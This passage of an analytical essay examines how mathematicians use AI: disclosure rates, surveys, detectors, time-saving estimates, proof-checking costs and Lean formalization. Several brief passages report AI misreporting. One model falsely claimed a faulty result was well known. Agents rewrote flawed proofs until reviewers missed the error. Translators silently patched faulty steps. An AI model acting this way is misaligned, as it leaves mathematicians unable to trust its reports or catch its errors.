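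The remaining gap, between 18% and 35%, reflects both real growth and differences in method. De Bie included papers cross-listed from other fields, where AI may be more common, while Jin and colleagues assigned each paper to its primary field. His category for minor uses covers only language, typesetting and figures, so using AI to write code or find references may count as mathematical use, though Jin and colleagues would call it non-substantive. A person may also understand an oddly worded statement that a model misreads. De Bie's sample of 152 papers has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points either way, and it comes from the week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, when AI was on many mathematicians' minds.

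### Asking the young

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three researchers at MIT, ran an anonymous survey on AI use, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. Between 17 September and 8 October 2026, 268 graduate students and postdocs responded, about 85% of them graduate students. Respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and most worked in pure mathematics.

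The three had already surveyed their own department. For the wider survey, they asked colleagues elsewhere to pass on the form, which also spread by word of mouth and through group chats for conferences and workshops. They warn against treating the results as rigorous data. People with strong feelings about AI, for or against, were probably more likely to answer, and the survey provides no data on professors. Almost all the answers arrived before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October.

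Of the 268 respondents, 227 answered a question about the tasks they use AI for. Brandenberger and colleagues note that the 15% who skipped it mostly use AI minimally, so probably no more than about 85% use it more than minimally. A question about how respondents pay for a subscription got 181 answers, which suggests that around two-thirds have one. Both figures are far above the share of papers that disclose AI use. A student who uses ChatGPT every week to understand other people's papers may have nothing to disclose in her own.

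In the written answers, thirteen people added that AI helps them explore and understand the literature. Others use it to prove technical lemmas, write and speed up code, find errors in drafts, or suggest where to start on a problem. One gave a model a test lemma for a project and received a faulty proof, along with a claim that the result was well known. The model could not produce a reference for that claim.

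Several respondents hold back from using AI for things they believe it can do. One uses it for technical lemmas and suspects that it could solve entire research problems, but chooses not to ask it to. Another knows that a program could run a model unattended for hours on a famous conjecture, but is "not too interested in doing that right now". A third belongs to a group that had agreed to work on a set of problems in the traditional way. A visiting student who heard about the work later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems.

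If that proof was correct, slow adoption delayed the group's result. The anecdotes can't show how common such delays are, but they do show that some are deliberate and would remain even if everyone knew what the models can do.

### Counts that do not depend on candour

One respondent, who does not use AI, doubted that people were truthful about how much they use it. Software that detects AI-written text offers a partial check. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (*SnapJudge*, 2026) removed proofs and paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT existed and had 15 language models write the missing passages. They then trained detectors to tell the originals from the replacements.

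The study tested one random proof and one random paragraph of prose from each of a sample of arXiv papers. By August 2026, its detector flagged 23.1% of the prose passages and 17.6% of the proofs in mathematics as AI-written, up from essentially none before 2023. False positives are rare, since the detector flagged only 0.008% of proofs from 2018, 2019 and 2021. It misses some AI text, particularly from models that were not in its training data. Because it checked only one proof per paper, the share of papers with at least one AI-written proof must be higher than 17.6%.

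In the same month, 9.9% of papers disclosed AI help with constructing proofs. The gap between the two percentages suggests that authors under-report, but the detector will also flag a proof that an author found herself and a model wrote out. The detector also flagged between 17% and 42% of human-written peer reviews that a model had only polished. Huang and colleagues built another version to separate polished from generated text. In any month, it classed at most 1.1% of recent arXiv passages as polished and up to 31.1% as generated. They conclude that authors now use AI for more than polishing, although no detector can show who had the idea for a proof.

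Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, counted submissions instead of analysing their text. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction. From 2022 until late 2025, the number of mathematics papers on arXiv with no computer science listing grew by about 7% a year. The growth rate then jumped in March 2026, the sharpest break in any field he examined. Submissions were 32% higher than a year earlier in May, 79% higher in August and 108% higher in September. About two-thirds of the September increase came from more distinct authors, which fits the wide spread of users that Jin and colleagues found.

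Comparing the two counts gives a rough check on whether authors disclose their use of AI. If submissions had followed their old trend, August's total would have been about 7% above the previous year's, so roughly 40% of the papers posted that month were in excess of the trend. Only 24% of August's papers disclosed any use of AI. If AI tools account for the whole excess, many authors used them without disclosing it.

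The "if" is needed because Contaldi infers the cause from timing and the pattern across fields, and he concedes that an unrelated change in the formal sciences could look the same. The two samples differ slightly, since Jin and colleagues included papers with a computer science listing and their August data end on the 20th. Still, the gap between 24% and 40% is wide, and it is in the same direction as the detector's result.

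### New models, publicity or new rules

The rise has at least three possible causes: better models, news of what existing models had done, and a greater willingness to disclose.

The timing roughly matches the release of better models. Contaldi's break comes two to four months after companies released models designed for long unsupervised work in late 2025, and he found no comparable break after earlier releases. Disclosed use then began rising faster in July. Jin and colleagues list the 50 oldest conjectures that papers with substantive AI use claim to have settled. Of these, 33 come from papers published in July and August, and 20 of those 33 name some version of GPT-5.6, which none of the earlier papers mention. These are the authors' own claims, and nobody has verified them as a group.

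This is weaker evidence that earlier models lacked the ability than it looks. Subscribers usually get the newest model by default, so the name of the model in a paper does not show that its predecessor would have failed. The Jacobian counterexample and OpenAI's ten August results also fell within the steepest part of the curve. The curve would look the same whether mathematicians had been waiting for a better model or had read the news and tried AI for the first time. The disclosure data cannot distinguish these explanations, but trying to reproduce the July and August results with spring models could.

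New rules explain less of the growth in disclosed AI use from March to May. In May, arXiv announced that it would suspend for a year any author whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. The Next Web reported the announcement, and Inside Higher Ed was discussing it by 22 May in *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026). According to CERN Courier (2026), the evidence might be invented references or a stray remark that the model left in the text. Authors who check everything don't risk suspension, so the rule gives them no new reason to disclose their use of AI. The growth also came largely before the rule could have affected papers.

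Most of the growth in disclosed AI use must be real, although norms may also have shifted without a rule. In June, a group of mathematicians and scholars called for transparency in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. But if greater openness were the only cause, disclosures of every kind should have grown at a similar pace. Between March and August, disclosed help with language grew less than fivefold, while disclosed help with proofs grew more than tenfold. A fading stigma could explain some of that gap, because it is more embarrassing to admit that a machine found your proof than that it fixed your English. However, the detector's figures for AI-written proofs, which don't depend on disclosure, also rose steeply.

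Counts made after 2026 will be harder to interpret, because disclosed use will jump wherever AI statements become compulsory, even if nobody changes how they work. De Bie reports that Springer will require an AI statement with every new submission by the end of the year. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes editorial boards that have not decided how to handle disclosure.

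When use doubles every six weeks, a profession that starts six weeks later has half as many AI-assisted papers in any given month. In June 2026, 4% of papers disclosed substantive use, but the figure would have been 8% if adoption had run six weeks earlier throughout. Low use in one month is therefore a poor measure of how late each result arrived, even if it can make mathematicians seem to be ignoring the tools.

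### Ability, habit or honesty

The rate of disclosed substantive use varies far more between fields than between months. Metric geometry has the highest rate, 13.11%, but only 305 papers. Combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements such as networks, is close behind at 11.74% and supplies almost a quarter of all the papers with substantive use. The rate is only 2.21% in the analysis of partial differential equations, a field similar in size to combinatorics. The table shows some of these rates alongside the growth in submissions between September 2025 and September 2026.

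| Field | Any disclosed AI use (Jin and colleagues) | Substantive use (Jin and colleagues) | Growth in submissions (Contaldi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 20.3% | 11.7% | 2.3 times |
| Number theory | 12.7% | 8.0% | 2.4–2.5 times |
| Algebraic geometry | 9.8% | 6.5% | 2.0 times |
| Differential geometry | 7.2% | 3.9% | 2.9 times |
| Numerical analysis | 8.3% | 1.9% | 1.6 times |

Combinatorics probably leads because the models are good at it and because it has many short, well-known questions. Fourteen of the 50 old conjectures on Jin and colleagues' list are Erdős's. A newcomer can copy such a question into a chat window, while a problem about differential equations may need pages of definitions first.

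Numerical analysts, who design and study methods of computation, disclose some AI use more often than differential geometers do, but fewer than a quarter of their papers that disclose it report substantive use. Much of their research consists of writing and testing programs, and help with code counts as non-substantive. The low rate of substantive use in this field therefore reflects the definition more than reluctance to use AI.

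Differential geometry submissions grew faster than those of any other field for which Contaldi gives a figure, yet the field's authors disclose substantive AI use at a third of the rate in combinatorics. Geometers may be less forthcoming, or they may have started using AI too late to appear in the disclosure count, which stops on 20 August, whereas the growth figure is for September. A hand count like De Bie's for differential geometry, repeated over several weeks, would show which explanation is right. Jin and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between explanations of this kind with their data.

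The low rate for partial differential equations matters most for the delay, because it could mean either that models fail there or that few people ask them. The best evidence that models can sometimes do such work is that one system solved the problem on equations with random noise in First Proof's second round. That is a single problem, and measuring how often models succeed would require putting a random sample of questions from the field to the same models that combinatorialists were already using.

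## Estimating how much research time the tools save

A mathematician can use AI every day and still publish at nearly the old rate, because the tools speed up only some parts of a project. In the blog post *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates the overall gain at around 50%, although AI now often does in a few minutes what used to take hours. Dynomight compares this to a trip from London to Rome, where a plane ten times faster would not shorten the journey to the airport or the wait to board.

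How much sooner results arrive with AI depends on how much of a project's time each stage takes and what AI does at that stage, so it can't be inferred from the share of papers that disclose AI use.

### The stages of a project

When mathematicians choose a problem, AI mostly makes it easier to begin. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, says he uses AI heavily, for everything from references to proofs, and has finally started on questions that had sat in his notes for years. AI can also propose questions. The MIT mathematician Pavel Etingof suggests uploading a project description, the main papers and a draft, and asking for a list of questions with first steps. He warns that many will be poor and that a beginner may not be able to tell which, so a student should ask an advisor before starting on any of them.

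AI saves time on the next stage, reading, mainly by shortening the search. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a doctoral student at Brandeis, told Understanding AI that he once had to read a 500-page textbook to borrow tools from an unfamiliar area, without knowing whether it applied to his problem. AI now points him to the results he needs, which he still reads himself. The reading itself is harder to hand over. Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, thinks AI summaries of papers are dangerous because they leave out critical hypotheses, and he would rather skim the introduction.

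Then the mathematician tries ideas, most of which fail. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used GPT-5 to investigate whether a popular optimization method, which Yurii Nesterov published in 1983, always settles on an answer. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025), he went through nearly a dozen approaches in about twelve hours over three days, checking each one himself, and he estimated that the work could have taken weeks without AI. Quanta Magazine reports that the twelve hours produced a proof of a simplified problem and that the full result took a few more days. Ryu also said that without AI he would have given up after three days. If so, AI didn't save him weeks, because he would not have found a proof without it. OpenAI had an interest in the story, and Ryu later went to work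 there.

Once an approach looks right, someone has to prove the technical lemmas. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues sketched a proof in algebraic geometry and asked a system built on Google's Gemini to fill in the details, which it did. Two people who worked at Google DeepMind at the time helped them, and part of the system was not public. A similar request worked less well for Pixton, who suggested an approach and received a four-step proof. The first step contained a small observation he had missed, but the other three relied on plausible lemmas with sketchy or wrong justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair them, then replaced all three steps with his own argument.

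The reported savings are largest for computation. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney told Quanta Magazine that he can do an experiment in 20 minutes that two years earlier would have taken him two weeks, though he added that most of the time it doesn't work. Terence Tao said that ChatGPT saved him several hours on one numerical calculation, according to The Decoder.

Writing is the last stage, and how much of it AI can take over depends on the kind of writing. For a talk, Pixton types a paragraph per slide, with instructions for layout and diagrams in brackets, and has a coding agent produce the slides. Etingof thinks it is usually quicker to write the text of a paper yourself than to find all the small errors in an AI's version.

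### From faster tasks to a faster project

Let *p* be the share of a project's time, measured before AI, that goes on tasks AI can speed up, and let *s* be how many times faster AI makes those tasks. The untouched part still takes 1 − *p* of the old time, and the accelerated part takes *p*/*s*. The project as a whole therefore runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However large *s* becomes, the factor can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

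Abhishek Saha, for example, got through weeks of routine work in a day with GPT-5.5 Pro. According to The Decoder, he described his new role on X as "conductor, rather than doubling up as the whole orchestra". Suppose that "weeks" means 15 working days, and that this was all the routine work in a project that would otherwise take 100 working days. Then *p* is 0.15 and *s* is 15. The project takes 85 + 1 = 86 days, and the formula gives 1/0.86, or about 1.16. Doing the routine work 15 times faster therefore makes the whole project about 16% faster, and doing it instantly would make the project only about 18% faster.

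Pixton's own estimate is almost the same. He writes in *Large Language Models in Math* (2026) that he uses AI fairly often but doesn't think it accelerates his research by more than 15% or so. With a 15% speedup, the same work takes 1/1.15 = 0.87 of the old time, so AI saves him at most about 13% of his hours. For that speedup, the formula gives a range for *p*, the share of his time that the affected tasks used to take. It is 13% if AI made those tasks instant and about 16% if it made them five times faster. This fits his remark that coding and literature searches, where AI helps him most, were never a large part of his work.

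The two reports can therefore both be true, and an enthusiast and a lukewarm user may disagree because their values of *p* differ. Saha does not say how often he can find a new three weeks of routine work for the model, but if he can do so every day, his *p* is far higher than 0.15 and his research has sped up enormously.

Pixton says that his main bottleneck is his own understanding of the mathematics, which depends largely on how long he has spent thinking about it, alone or with other mathematicians. His *Large Language Models in Math* (August 2025) listed AI as helpful for code, literature searches and typesetting, and as unhelpful for proofs, reading papers and learning mathematics. By August 2026 he had found one important new use, which he calls sanity checking. He writes out a statement he doesn't fully understand and asks whether it has a simple proof or an obvious counterexample.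 He thinks some uses of AI became a net gain for his understanding in 2026, but a small one. Over the same twelve months, AI went from solving olympiad problems to disproving the unit distance conjecture.

Other mathematicians were getting much more from AI in the summer of 2025. In their Amazon Science essay *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026) describe writing a 50-page paper in three weeks that summer, which would normally have taken months. They study the theory of machine learning, and the paper is about a network of learning programs that each see only part of the data. They told the AI what they believed to be true and roughly why, and it turned this into precise statements and proofs. It also proved a lemma they didn't know, which simplified their argument. Its proofs were right perhaps three-quarters of the time, and it once spent hours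 on printing the number of a loop.

If "months" means three months, or 13 weeks, Kearns and Roth worked 4.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, it would have had to take over at least 77% of the old working time. This is plausible only because they already had the outline of the proofs in mind, so most of what remained was detail. Pixton allowed for such cases in his notes from that August, writing that asking AI for a proof by standard methods might be reasonable for some people in some fields, though it was not close to being very useful to him.

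| | Work covered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Williamson | One computer experiment | 20 minutes instead of two weeks |
| Saha | Routine work | One day instead of weeks |
| Ryu | The search for one proof | Days instead of weeks, or instead of never |
| Kearns and Roth | One paper with the proofs already outlined | Three weeks instead of months |
| dynomight | All mathematical work | About 1.5 times as fast |
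| Pixton | All research | At most about 1.15 times as fast |

The gains shrink as the work covered grows, as the formula predicts. All are people's own estimates, and nobody did the same work both with and without AI.

The two estimates that cover all of a person's work roughly indicate how long the adoption delay is on an ordinary project. A project that takes 12 months without AI would take 10.4 months at Pixton's rate and 8 months at dynomight's. A mathematician who ignored AI throughout would finish between about seven weeks and four months later than one who used it.

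This calculation applies only when the mathematician leads the project. When a model can do all of it, *p* is close to 1 and the tools save nearly all of the project's time. Timothy Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro open problems in number theory, and in under two hours it improved a known bound, according to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*. Gowers said his own mathematical contribution was zero. But Pixton points out that models have a low success rate on problems one has reason to think are hard, and many of his own problems are open-ended, such as finding a good formula for something.

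The formula also assumes that the mathematician keeps doing the same tasks, but people do tasks more often when they become easier. Etingof describes choosing each next step by weighing its usefulness against its difficulty, and says that AI can make it worth doing examples and calculations that would otherwise be too much trouble. A mathematician who runs ten experiments instead of one may learn much more without finishing sooner.

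The tools can also slow a task down. Before Pixton can ask a model a question, he has to write a self-contained description of it, with all its special conventions, and then wait up to three hours for a serious answer. If he might settle the question himself in that time, *s* is below 1. He therefore asks when he is about to take a break anyway.

### Early users of Google's AI co-mathematician

Some of these difficulties come from using a chat window for research that lasts weeks. Google built a system to address this, and *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) reports on its first users. The mathematician agrees on goals with a coordinating agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out work. The agent then starts several lines of work in parallel and passes on requests from the mathematician, who can step in at any time. Other agents review each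 write-up, and the system keeps a record of failed approaches.

Marc Lackenby used a system of AI agents to answer a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. The question was whether every finite group can be described by a list of generators and relations in which removing any single relation makes the group infinite, and the answer is yes. One agent wrote a proof, and a reviewing agent found a hole in it. Lackenby read the proof and the review, saw that the strategy was clever, and knew how to fill the hole. He concluded that the system works best when the user knows the area.

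Semon Rezchikov used an AI system to prove a technical lemma that other AI systems had failed to prove from the same prompt, though nobody ran repeated trials. The system also helped him quickly rule out an approach that he thought he could easily have spent a week on otherwise. Gergely Bérczi prepared a note for the system with background, known methods and hints from an earlier system, and got proofs of two conjectures. People were still checking the proofs when the paper came out. Bérczi found that using the system well takes skill, and he expects mathematicians' results to differ a lot depending on that skill.

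Zheng and colleagues thank more than 30 people for testing the system and describe three cases in detail, all of them successes. They acknowledge that other users found it less effective for their work, but don't say how many. They report that an agent that can't repair an argument may keep rewriting it until the reviewing agents no longer detect the error, which leaves a flawed proof that is hard for a person to see through. In other cases the agents never agree, and the text gets worse with each round. Users learned to recognise this and to trust the result less. The system is also far worse than a person at deciding what to do when something unplanned happens during hours of unsupervised work.

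### Choosing not to delegate

Some mathematicians do part of their work themselves even though they know AI could do it. Etingof (2026) recommends this to students in *Use of AI in mathematical research*, a guide for young mathematicians from May. His main rule is that they "keep abreast" of the mathematics they discuss with AI. He says students who use AI's output in a paper should check every detail, rewrite it in their own way, and be able to explain it on the spot.

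One of his reasons is the risk of error, which will matter less as models improve. Another is that students learn by struggling with problems, and he compares using AI for an advisor's exercises to training for a marathon on a motorcycle. He thinks this matters more for people with less experience. He also considers discovery the most enjoyable part of mathematics and sees no point in handing it over to AI. He concludes that AI should let people achieve more in mathematics without reducing the time or effort they spend on it. Anyone who follows this advice puts the saved hours back into the project.

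Two answers to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues reflect the same reasons. One young mathematician enjoys the "maximum AI" version of mathematics less than the familiar kind and may leave the field because of it. Another got a first paper because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations, which AI could easily do today. That respondent wants professors to keep giving such projects to doctoral students, having gained a mentor as well as a paper from the project.

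Kearns and Roth, who gained so much from AI, also suggest that junior researchers write some papers without it, even when using it would be faster. Researchers need experience to notice which quarter of the AI's proofs is wrong, and they have always got that experience by working through details themselves.

Results that arrive late for these reasons count as adoption delay, even though better publicity or cheaper subscriptions would not make them arrive sooner. Training students slowly may also help the profession get more from the tools later, when those students are directing the tools.

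### What better habits could fix

If the tools fit badly into the way mathematicians work, one could argue that mathematicians should work differently, and that everything they lose through poor fit is adoption delay. A dynomight post comes close to this view. It compares automating parts of an old routine to using batteries exactly as we do now after their price has fallen to 1% of today's.

The co-mathematician's results give some support to the argument. The system, which runs on Gemini 3.1, solved 48% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had solved 19%. The system did better because of how it organised its work and because it had no limit on computing. However, few mathematicians had access to it.

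Ordinary users can also gain from organising their work with AI better. *Recursions for Mock Theta Functions* (2026) used GPT-5.5 through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, on a standard subscription. Its method came from software development, where programmers give an agent reusable instructions for each kind of task. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also reproduced the complete argument in a more technical form. The mathematicians checked the proofs themselves. If a mathematician with the same subscription typed the question into a chat window and gave up after one wrong answer, the resulting delay would be due to adoption.

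It also helps mathematicians to have a second model look for errors in a proof before they read it. Etingof recommends this, and Idrissi asks two or three models to find what is wrong with any promising argument. There is evidence that the checker should be a different model from the one that wrote the proof. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (Henkel, 2025) reviews tests in which OpenAI's o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly and 85–88% of proofs by three other models. Etingof and Idrissi both warn that models can agree and still be wrong, since they can make the same errors. A second model might still have saved Pixton some of the days he spent on three bad lemmas.

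It would not have given him the proof. Better habits also can't do much about the models' low success rate on hard problems, their poor explanations, or their trouble with open-ended questions. Pixton had experimented with language models for three years by August 2025 and used them often in 2026, so inexperience is unlikely to explain much of his 15%. The models lack these abilities, at least in his kind of mathematics. They may also lack the ability to choose problems. In December 2026, a mathematician with 45 years in the field argued in Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* that current models would not have known which questions to ask to invent the mathematics behind faster MRI scans. This is one person's untested judgement.

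Even if habits accounted for the entire difference between Pixton's 15% and dynomight's 50%, better habits would shorten Pixton's year-long project from 10.4 months to 8. The true saving is probably smaller, because the two do different mathematics. To save much more time, a model would have to do the thinking that Pixton calls his bottleneck. He would then have a theorem sooner but would still need time to understand it. If the model also helped him understand faster, he could save that time as well, and dynomight expects that mathematics could go a lot faster with a human still involved. However, Pixton found that the models of August 2026 explained things poorly.

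## Counting the cost of checking AI proofs

An expert still has to check any proof a model writes, and the hours spent checking reduce whatever time the model saved. A wrong proof can take as long to read as a correct one. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that one false claim in the middle of an argument can leave every later step valid in itself, with no visible sign of the error.

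Human proofs contain errors too, but their readers have more information for judging them. A referee often knows whether an author's earlier papers were correct. A model writes right and wrong steps in the same fluent prose, and its success on one lemma is weak evidence that it will get the next one right. An expert's sense of where an argument should be difficult is also less helpful with AI proofs. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI proofs tend to be wordy and are often needlessly complicated.

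One of the proofs that Feng and colleagues describe had an invalid step, repeated a known result and answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. The question concerned infinite networks that need uncountably many colours if no two linked points may share one. It was whether every finite piece of such a network could still contain a large group of points with no links among them. A Google model proved that it could, but one step was invalid without the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. The checkers repaired the step by assuming the hypothesis, then found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper by Erdős and two co-authors. After consulting outside experts, they also learned that the problem on Bloom's website was not the one Erdős intended. The site had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left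 out a condition on the size of the network.

### The price of one new result

Let *h* be the expert hours that one check takes, and *q* the share of candidate proofs that are correct, new and about the intended question. Then

expert hours per new result = *h* / *q*.

If a check takes four hours and one candidate in ten passes, each new result costs 40 hours of checking.

Google's attempt on the Erdős problems is a good source for *q* because Feng and colleagues published their failures. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, they gave Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia's verifier, which looks for errors in the answers, passed 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them working outside their own specialities, quickly narrowed these down to 27 for specialists to examine. The team could not grade 12 of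 the 212, in some cases because the question was open-ended. The table shows the results for the other 200.

| Outcome | Candidates | Checks per new result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proof | 137 | 27.4 |
| Correct proof, but not of the question Erdős meant | 50 | 10 |
| Correct answer to the intended question, already in the literature | 8 | 1.6 |
| Correct, intended and apparently new | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 40 |

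So *q* was 2.5%. Feng and colleagues do not report how long the checks took. If each took four hours, checking took 160 hours, or four working weeks, per new result. Their two-stage method might have taken about as long. If the 212 quick looks took one hour each and the 27 careful checks took 20 hours each, the total was roughly 150 hours per new result.

Three of the five results settle only one part of a multi-part problem, and the team's experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself. Feng and colleagues add that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions. That expert would have lost time by checking 40 candidates to get one proof. The system's advantage was that it tried problems no expert had found time for.

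The pass rate determines whether proving or checking limits output. Suppose an expert can spend 40 hours a week checking proofs, each check takes four hours, and the models produce one new result a week, mixed in with failed attempts.

| Pass rate *q* | Candidates per new result | Expert hours per new result | New results confirmed per week | What limits output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 1 | Proving |
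| 20% | 5 | 20 | 1 | Proving |
| 10% | 10 | 40 | 1 | Both |
| 5% | 20 | 80 | 0.5 | Checking |
| 2.5% | 40 | 160 | 0.25 | Checking |

Above 10%, the expert can check every candidate proof, so only more productive models would yield more results. Below 10%, some good proofs go unread. If a check took one hour instead of four, this threshold would fall to 2.5%, which was Google's rate.

Checking can become the limit again as models improve. GPT-6 Astra proved seven of ten lemmas in First Proof's October round. At that rate, the expert would spend 5.7 hours checking for each correct proof and could confirm seven a week. If the model supplied 20 a week, most would have to wait.

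### The ten solutions that GPT-5 found

Aletheia correctly answered 13 questions as they were intended, but eight of them already had answers in the literature. OpenAI had publicly made a similar mistake in October 2025, when Kevin Weil announced ten Erdős solutions as new although GPT-5 had found them in published papers. According to The Decoder, Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", because "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. The OpenAI researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake.

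Under the cost model, the ten answers contributed no new results, but they were still useful. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list the ten problems and ten others for which GPT-5 found published partial progress. They note that mathematicians had wasted considerable effort on problems that had already been solved.

Google's team knew about this episode and still overcounted at first. Its count of new solutions fell from nine to five as the team found earlier solutions in the literature, not errors in the proofs. Some of the earlier solutions were very hard to find. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers one of the problems, and the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had posed it. Another problem is a variant of one from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

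Feng and colleagues found that settling novelty and intended meaning took longer than checking correctness or any other step. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing it. They searched Aletheia's reasoning for signs of copying but could not rule out indirect copying. Better literature search makes novelty easier to check, as GPT-5's finds suggest, but a search that turns up nothing cannot prove that a result is new. Feng and colleagues therefore describe their count of new results as an upper bound.

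As *From Solvers to Research* points out, 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions the system found in the literature, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were really open.

### What Lean can and cannot check

Once Lean's kernel has accepted every step of a formal proof, an expert needs to read only the definitions and the statement. If Lean had checked Google's 200 candidates without any work from experts, it would have eliminated the 137 wrong proofs. Experts would then have checked 63 candidates to find five new results, or about 13 per result instead of 40. The 50 correct proofs of the wrong question would have remained, because Lean checks a proof only against its formal statement. Only someone who knows what Erdős meant can check that the statement matches his question.

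Mistakes in formal statements are a problem even in collections that people have already reviewed. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports audits of three such collections, each of which contained defective statements labelled as correct. In one, eight of the 12 flagged statements had real defects. Numerical tests also caught many defects that AI judges had missed. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) finds that language models catch most faulty statements but also raise many false alarms, so a person still has to decide which statements are faulty. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, includes easier variants of some problems as a safeguard. If a program disproves a variant that mathematicians know to be true, a definition is probably wrong.

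Even when the formal statement is right, Lean may not have checked the argument in the accompanying paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports this mismatch for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. *AIProver* (2026) notes that a model translating a proof into Lean may also repair a faulty step without telling anyone. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is true in either case, but mathematicians who study the written proof may be studying an argument that nobody has verified. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That result limits what anyone can guarantee but doesn't show how often translations go wrong.

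### What formalization costs now

Until recently, formalizing a major theorem took years. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard started a multi-year project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, initially assuming the mathematics known by about the 1980s without formalizing it. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude formalized the whole proof in eleven days in September 2026, with about fourteen million lines of code. It built partly on Buzzard's project. *AIProver* reports that Claude generated six billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

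*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) describes more fully how people and models divided the work. The conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in preprints of 2002 and 2003, is that a closed three-dimensional space is a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can be shrunk to a point. Three engineers and a group of mathematicians began in May 2026 by having models formalize whole chapters of background. The models produced roughly 500,000 lines of code, but progress was slow and the quality was disappointing.

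In September the team started again with 90 milestones, intermediate results that each had a precise Lean statement. Mathematicians reviewed these statements before or during the work, and models, mainly GPT-6 Astra, wrote the proofs. One review found that a statement was missing a necessary assumption. The main phase took just over two weeks and cost about $25,000, including $20,000 for AI subscriptions. The mathematicians did not try to read the final proof, which has about 2.8 million lines.

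The two-week figure leaves out months of preparation. But it might also overstate the time needed to formalize an ordinary paper. By GPT-6 Astra's estimate, about 48% of the code is background that a better library would already contain. The team needed about 650,000 lines for one classical fact that its source, a 2007 book, uses in a footnote. A short combinatorial proof that uses only material in Mathlib would need far less code. However, the team had a detailed book by human experts to follow, and a new AI proof would not come with one.

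### How people use formalization tools

Mathematicians may also be slow to use the tools. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an experiment and a survey. In the experiment, run from May to August 2025, seven people with Lean experience formalized six short problems and their proofs. Each participant could use any AI tool on three problems and none on the other three.

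Access to AI raised the probability of getting both the statement and the proof right by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50). It had no significant effect on time. Participants were an estimated seven minutes slower per problem with AI, but the interval runs from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower, so the experiment can't rule out a large saving or a large loss. Part of the difficulty was writing the statements. One problem asked how many ways there are to cover a two-by-three board with dominoes and single squares, which is easy to solve but cumbersome to state in Lean. The participant who relied most on AI had little experience with Lean or mathematics and solved only one problem.

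The survey followed in October and November 2025 and drew 31 usable responses. Of the 27 people who described the workflow they wanted, about 70% wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, two-thirds wanted to keep creative or strategic control, and four (15%) never wanted to use AI. The most common complaint was that the tools were unreliable. Collins and colleagues recruited mostly through mailing lists and X, so these shares may not hold for mathematicians in general.

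Both parts of the study came before the spread of coding agents that can work for hours unattended. *Lea* (2026) argues that newer formalization agents don't fit what the respondents asked for, because these agents take over more of the work. But wanting control need not slow a project down. The Poincaré team went faster once mathematicians had set the milestones and left the proofs to the models. The platform used for the Fermat formalization has a similar arrangement, in which people review the goal, the definitions and the main lemmas, and agents add whatever else the proof needs (*Prove2Me*, 2026).

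### Letting AI check AI

Having a second model look for errors in a written proof takes less work than checking the proof in Lean. In Google's December 2025 experiment, 68.5% of the 200 gradable answers that Aletheia's verifier passed were wrong. Nobody graded the answers it rejected, so we don't know how many of those were correct.

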